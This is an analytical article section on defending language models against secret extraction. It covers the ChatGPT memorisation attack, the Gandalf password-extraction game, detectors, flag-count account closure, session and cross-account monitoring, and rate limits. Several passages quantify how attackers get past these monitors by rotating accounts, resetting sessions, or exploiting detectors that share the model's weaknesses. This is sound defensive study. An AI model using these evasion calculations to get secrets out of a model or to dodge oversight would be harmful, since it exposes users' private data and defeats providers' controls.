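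In the Beta example, an untried target has an expected success rate of 9.1%, which falls to 7.4% after one failure. An attacker with plenty of untried targets should therefore move on after each failure if switching is free and the secrets are equally valuable. One attempt at each of 1,000 targets yields about 91 secrets at 11 cents each, while 1,000 attempts on a single target give an 89% chance of one secret. An attacker who follows the stopping rule on one target at a time pays about $2.87 per secret.

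Once the attacker has tried every target, it makes sense to try the remaining ones again. A second attempt at each of the 909 targets left yields about 67 more secrets. The stopping point for each target is still 1,996 failures if the attacker has enough money.

Having many targets also makes preparation worthwhile. Finding a phrasing that works, or training a decoder to recover numbers from faint leaks, may take far more effort than one secret is worth. But if the result works on thousands of users, the effort per user can be negligible.

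The ChatGPT study shows how large the difference between one secret and any secret can be. More than 93% of the memorized passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted appeared only once in the whole run, and about 4% appeared twice. From those two figures, the Good–Turing method, a standard way to estimate the frequency of rare items, gives the expected number of times that a passage seen once would appear in another run of the same size:

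2 × 4% / 93% ≈ 0.09

By this rough estimate, extracting one such passage again with the same untargeted method would take at least eleven more runs on average and cost over $2,000, whereas extracting a memorized passage of any kind cost two cents.

Asking ChatGPT for specific passages rarely worked. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% exactly. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%, so the text was probably still in ChatGPT but hard to extract deliberately.

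Even a very large untargeted search can miss most of what a particular attacker might want. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the open model GPT-Neo 6B and searched the output for about 5,000 passages that the model could complete from their openings. Only a little over a third appeared. Generating each hundred billion tokens would cost $150,000 at Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's output price.

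The same methods are far more productive for an attacker who will take anybody's details. Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 answers that their attack drew from ChatGPT and found that 16.9% contained memorized personal information. What looked like personal information was genuine 85.8% of the time, so this attacker could skip most of the checking. The attack was specific to one 2023 model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

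## How detection and limits cut attempts short

Because each attempt takes little effort, an attacker can keep trying for as long as the service allows. Many services therefore run a detector alongside the model to flag requests and answers that look like part of an attack. The service can then withhold the answer or close the account, so the attacker has to get the secret before being flagged.

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing the secret and, independently, a probability d of drawing a flag. The service withholds flagged answers and closes the account at the first flag. An attempt can then end in three ways:

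- The detector flags it, with probability d, and the race is over.
- It goes unflagged and the answer contains the secret, with probability p(1 − d).
- It goes unflagged and the answer is useless, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker tries again from the same position.

If L is the chance that the account eventually gets the secret, then L = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Solving for L gives

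L = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, L is 0.0095/0.0595, or about 16%. Without a detector, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts and would eventually succeed if they kept trying. With a detector, the attack ends in either success or detection after about 17 attempts on average.

A more lenient service might close the account only at the third flag. The attacker can then keep trying after each of the first two flags, and fails only if three flags come before any leak. The chance of that is 0.84³, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of a leak. An attacker with ten separate accounts, each closed at its first flag, fails only if all ten are closed before any leak, and so succeeds 82% of the time.

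An attacker with three accounts, each closed at the first flag, has the same 41% chance of success as one with a single account closed at the third. The chance depends on the total number of flags the attacker can absorb, so a service that closes accounts promptly in effect replaces a limit on attempts with a limit on identities. In this example, four identities are enough for an even chance. By the same break-even reasoning as for attempts, a secret worth $50 is no longer worth pursuing once each new identity costs more than about $8.

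### When flags miss the attempts that succeed

The formula assumes that successful and failed attempts are equally likely to be flagged, but in practice the two rates can differ a great deal. Suppose the detector also compares each answer with the secret and flags 90% of the answers that contain it, while still flagging 5% of the rest. The chance of a leak falls from 16% to 1.7%, though the overall flag rate rises only from 5% to 5.85%.

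If a detector has the same weaknesses as the model, a request that gets past one will tend to get past the other, and the detector will mostly flag attempts that would have failed anyway.

An average flag rate also hides differences between attackers. Suppose half of them use requests the detector flags 10% of the time, and the other half use requests it never flags. The average flag rate is still 5%. But the first half succeed 8.3% of the time and the second half always succeed if they keep going, so the overall chance of a leak is 54%.

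### What flags cost ordinary users

Detectors also flag innocent requests. If the false-flag rate is 0.5%, someone who sends 200 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Closing accounts at the first flag would therefore remove most regular users, while closing them at the third would remove about 8%. A service might prefer to wait for the third flag, even though this gives attackers more attempts.

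If a million users each sent 200 requests, about 8 per cent of them, or 80,000 people, would lose their accounts at the third flag. If 100 of the million were attackers and the service caught them all, only about one in 800 closed accounts would belong to an attacker.

The count also has to expire. A user who sends 200 requests a month will send 2,400 in a year and collect about 12 false flags, so a lifetime limit of three flags would eventually close nearly every active account. Resetting the count each month clears innocent users' false flags, but it also clears the flags attackers have collected.

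These figures apply only if every user has the same false-flag rate. False flags probably affect mostly people whose work resembles an attack, such as security staff or a novelist writing about a hacker. If 2% of users have a false-flag rate of 25% and the others have none, the average is again 0.5%. Only that 2% would lose their accounts, after about 12 requests on average, and any new accounts they opened would last no longer.

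### The Gandalf password game

The largest public test of these trade-offs with a real secret comes from an online game. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose system prompt contains a password that players try to extract. A player who enters the correct password moves on to a harder level, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was a leak to measure success. The researchers work for Lakera, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that added defences are worthwhile. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

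In October and early November 2024, about 15,000 players submitted 279,675 attacks. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three versions: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a bot that talks only about wizards. All three models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products.

The study uses three measures. The attacker failure rate is the share of attacking sessions that never get the password. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary users' sessions that the defence does not block. Attacks per exploit is the average number of attacks sent by the players who succeeded. For GPT-4 as a general chatbot, the two attacker measures were:

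| Defence | Attackers who failed | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 |
| Short instruction and a word filter | 43% | 16.4 |
| Short instruction and a second model as checker | 39% | 13.9 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 |
| Long instruction, word filter and checker | 78% | 86.6 |

The last row shows a lower failure rate than the row above it because only the most skilled or most stubborn players reached the combined defence. They had to beat all three middle levels first.

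Neither attacker measure gives a per-attempt success rate, because both depend on when players give up. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success and everyone quits after ten. About 90% of players fail, and those who succeed need only about five attempts on average, although a player who never quit would need 100 on average. Pfister and colleagues describe attacks per exploit in words as all attacks divided by all successes, which would come closer to 100, but their formula leaves out the failed sessions. The measure can therefore be low even when most attackers fail. Against GPT-4o-mini as a summariser with every defence on, 83% of attackers failed, but those who succeeded needed two attacks on average.

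The share of players who beat the final level is also unclear. The paper reports that 2.9% of those who played that level in the general version beat it. That figure matches the share of all players who beat it (0.7%) divided by the share who beat the three levels before it (24.4%). But the failure rates in the appendix imply that about a fifth of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sessions at that level succeeded. Many players who qualified for the final level probably never tried it.

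The checker was weaker than the researchers expected. They think this is partly because the same model both answered the player and checked the answer, so the same attacks worked in both roles.

The three middle defences caught different attacks. When the researchers resubmitted players' last prompts, leaving out those that the short instruction alone had stopped, only about 15% were blocked by all three. Blocking a request if any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks. To measure how often harmless requests would be blocked too, the researchers wrote 60 that were designed to look suspicious, such as a question about good ways to protect a password. Only 62% of these got through when one flag was enough to block a request, compared with 99% when all three defences had to flag it.

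### Closing the session after repeated flags

The researchers then tested the rule from the race, which ends a session after a fixed number of flags. They took sessions in which the player had found the password and the last prompt had got past all three defences, ran every prompt through the defences, and counted the flags. Closing the session at the third flag would have stopped 75% of these attackers, because the defences flagged their earlier failed attempts.

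This was a replay of old sessions, so the players could not react. A player who knew a third flag would end the session might have been more careful after the second, or given up. The 75% figure is also for a single session. If an attacker can start again, and each new session has the same independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten sessions succeeds is 94%.

How often the defences wrongly refuse ordinary users depends on what they ask about. With all the defences on, GPT-4 wrongly refused 1.9% of 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 26% of suspicious-looking ones, though the second sample was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. Pfister and colleagues use the binomial formula to estimate the chance that a session is completed with fewer than three flagged requests. In a session of ten requests, the third-flag rule would cut off fewer than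 one ordinary user in 1,000 but about half of the users with suspicious-looking questions.

Carrying the flag count over between sessions would be much harsher on ordinary users. At a false-flag rate of 1.9%, 73% of them would reach three flags within 200 requests. Most of the false flags on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini came from the word filter, which blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", so a better filter could lower that share considerably.

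The best threshold for closing a session depends on how much the operator values stopping attackers relative to letting users finish their sessions. Each defence's score is a weighted average of the attacker failure rate and the session completion rate. When session completion had 40% of the weight and users asked suspicious-looking questions, closing the session at the second flag scored highest.

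Measuring completed sessions also doesn't show whether a defense shortens the model's answers. The long instruction to guard the password made GPT-4's answers to ordinary requests about 15% shorter at the median, even though the model refused none of them.

### Judging the whole session

A detector that considers many requests together can use evidence too weak to act on in a single request. Suppose a mildly suspicious feature appears in 20% of an attacker's requests and 5% of an ordinary user's. Judging each user on one request would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary users and catch only 20% of attackers. Counting how often the feature appears over a longer session separates the two groups, for the same reason that a majority vote lets an attacker combine faint leaks.

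| Requests counted | Alarm at | Attackers caught | Ordinary users flagged | Secret already out (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 59% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 100 | 12 | 98.7% | 0.4% | 63% |

The last column gives the chance that the attacker already has the secret when the count is complete. Waiting for more requests reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, but it also gives the attacker more attempts. A session count is therefore most useful for protecting secrets with a low per-attempt extraction rate. At p = 0.01%, only 1% of attackers would have succeeded within the 100 requests.

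Balashov and colleagues built a session detector for their simulated company assistant. Its inputs include how unusual each request is, whether successive requests narrow in on one subject, and whether an answer quotes internal documents that the user didn't ask for. In their results table, the detector caught 90% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate and 75% at a 5% rate. A simpler rule based on keywords and refusals caught 60% and 40% at the same false-alarm rates. The paper's introduction reports 96% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, which conflicts with the table.

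Even the better detectors would produce mostly false alarms in a real company. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 10% of harmless conversations. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be real attacks, so closing accounts over an alarm would be a poor response.

Balashov and colleagues simulated an assistant that lost access to internal data for the rest of a conversation once a detector's suspicion score passed a threshold, but could still answer from general knowledge. They report that this "drastically reduced" successful attacks, with some false alarms, but give no figure. All their defences combined prevented the complete theft of a secret in over 95% of attack dialogues, while the unprotected system leaked the whole secret in most of them. Attackers could still steal part of a secret, and knowing seven digits of a nine-digit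 code leaves only 100 possibilities. The researchers themselves wrote the conversations used to train and test the detector, so results with real attackers and real employees could be quite different.

Counting requests does not help when an attacker's requests look like everyone else's. Fairoze and colleagues recovered protected numbers from answers to requests for lists of random numbers, which many people might send. If a feature is equally common among attackers and ordinary users, a thousand requests contain no more evidence than one. A leak can even happen without an attacker. In Gandalf's first level, where GPT-3.5 had no instruction to keep the password secret, it revealed the password in reply to 3.9% of ordinary prompts.

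### Looking across sessions and accounts

An attacker can reset any per-session count by opening a new session every few requests. *Magnet* (2026), which studies how people build up harmful capabilities through a series of innocent-looking tasks, finds that detection within single sessions fails because no session contains the whole goal. It recommends tracking what a user has obtained over time instead of judging the intent behind each request. To protect a secret, this could mean recording how much of a protected document a user has received in total.

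The same problem arises when an attacker uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who divides a hacking task among many accounts, so that each request appears benign on its own, and proposes monitoring that connects them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that reasons over many separate conversations. It reduced misuse, but attacks split into small parts could still often evade it. Both papers concern dangerous assistance rather than the theft of secrets. Repeated attempts at one secret may be easier to connect than the steps of a hacking task because they share a target, unless their wording hides it.

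Groups of colluding accounts are hard to find partly because they are such a small share of all users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies model copying in which every colluding account sends as many queries as a typical customer, so no account stands out. Its experiments used sets of at most 364 accounts, and the 50 colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each set. Among 100,000 accounts, the same 50 would be 0.05%, so a method that works in the experiments could still fail at a large provider.

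### What developers have reported about coordinated accounts

Developers have published a lot about coordinated accounts in 2026, nearly all of it about distillation, in which a company tries to copy a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. These reports show how attackers respond when a provider closes accounts, but they do not measure how often anyone steals a password or a private document.

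Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and seemed harmless. The pattern became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Whenever Anthropic banned one of these accounts, another replaced it.

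The largest campaign came later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. This is consistent with account bans doing little to stop an operator who has many more accounts.

One case in the September report resembles an attack on a secret. An unnamed lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each built differently, to find out which would make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the lab reused those techniques in a larger campaign. The low average success rate across the 12,000 would have badly understated the risk from the next request. However, the reasoning belonged to the model's developer and was valuable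 as training material, rather than being a user's private data.

Providers can also miss a campaign because each sees only part of it. A 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, reports that the China-based companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms. It advises model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records.

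Methods that catch distillation may miss the extraction of a secret, which needs far fewer requests. Copying a model's abilities takes many thousands or millions of answers. If each attempt to extract a secret has a 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and ten accounts could make those with 30 requests each. That is too little traffic to stand out by volume, so a detector would have to recognise what the requests have in common.

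### Limits on the number of requests

The query limits that Hayes and colleagues suggest don't depend on what a request means, so they also apply to attempts that no detector would flag.

A daily limit mainly delays an attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the service allows 100 attempts a day, the attacker needs 693 attempts, or seven days, for an even chance of extracting the secret, and 30 days for a 95% chance. The delay helps if something happens in the meantime, such as a weekly staff review of unusual accounts or the secret expiring. If the secret is a code that is valid for one day, the attacker gets only 100 attempts, which have a 9.5% chance of extracting it. If nothing changes, the attacker just has to wait. Using ten accounts would cut the seven days to less than one.

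How much a daily limit helps depends on how often the detector flags attempts. With a flag rate of 5%, an account that closes at the first flag has less than a 1% chance of lasting for 100 attempts, so a limit of 100 a day hardly matters. If the flag rate is only 0.1%, the same as p, the attacker is about as likely to succeed as to be flagged first, and one or the other happens after 500 attempts on average. The daily limit then spreads those attempts over five days.

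Limits also affect ordinary customers. A person chatting may never send 100 requests in a day, but a program that sorts a company's email can send thousands. An operator could set a low limit only for requests that involve sensitive data, so that the program can keep working on everything else.

### Comparing the defences

The first example, with p = 1%, d = 5% and closure at the first flag, makes it possible to compare defences directly.

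| Change | Chance of a leak, one account | Chance of a leak, ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 82% |
| Halve the success rate p | 8.7% | 60% |
| Double the flag rate d | 8.3% | 58% |
| Catch 90% of answers that contain the secret | 1.7% | 16% |
| Keep the secret out of the model's reach | 0% | 0% |

Halving p and doubling d help the defender almost equally. Doubling d is slightly better because the service also withholds more of the successful answers. But it can be much worse for ordinary users, because making the detector sensitive enough to double d may also double false flags. If the false-flag rate rises from 0.5% to 1% of requests, the share of users who get three or more flags in 200 requests rises from 8% to 32%.

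One way to lower p is to give the model a narrower job. This helped in Gandalf, where players facing GPT-4 beat 1.73 levels on average in the general version, 1.37 in the wizard version and 1.28 in the summariser. Another is to train the model on known attacks, which helps for a while. Balashov and colleagues tried 50 new attacks on their model, and 30 succeeded. After they trained the model to refuse those 30, it resisted 25 of them, but some new variations got through.

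Checking answers for the secret does much better in the table because it targets the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The operator has to know what the secret looks like, which is easy for a password but hard for a private fact that a model can express in many ways. In a simulation by Balashov and colleagues, a second model flagged 88% of the unauthorised text in the answers. Such a check also misses answers that leak the secret without containing it, like the lists of random numbers.

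They also planted decoy secrets in the training data and raised an alarm whenever one appeared in an answer. Ordinary users have little reason to ask for a secret that doesn't exist, so false alarms should be rare. Each decoy also gives attackers who can't test their candidates one more plausible wrong answer.

Only the last row of the table stays at zero no matter how many accounts the attacker has, because an attacker can only guess at a secret that never enters the training data or the context. A password rarely needs to be in a system prompt, for example, because an ordinary program can check it without showing it to the model. A company can also have its search system check each user's permissions before passing a document to the assistant, though this doesn't help if the model memorized the document in training. When a developer can't leave a secret out of the training data, differential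 privacy can limit the risk but not remove it.

But many products are useful because the model has the private data. Balashov and colleagues tried giving their assistant only a description of each sensitive document, such as its length and subject. This stopped the assistant from leaking the details, but also from answering questions about them. A personal assistant that books medical appointments has to know something about the user's health, and a system prompt has to be in the model's context to shape its behaviour. For secrets like these, the operator has to rely on the other defences in the table.
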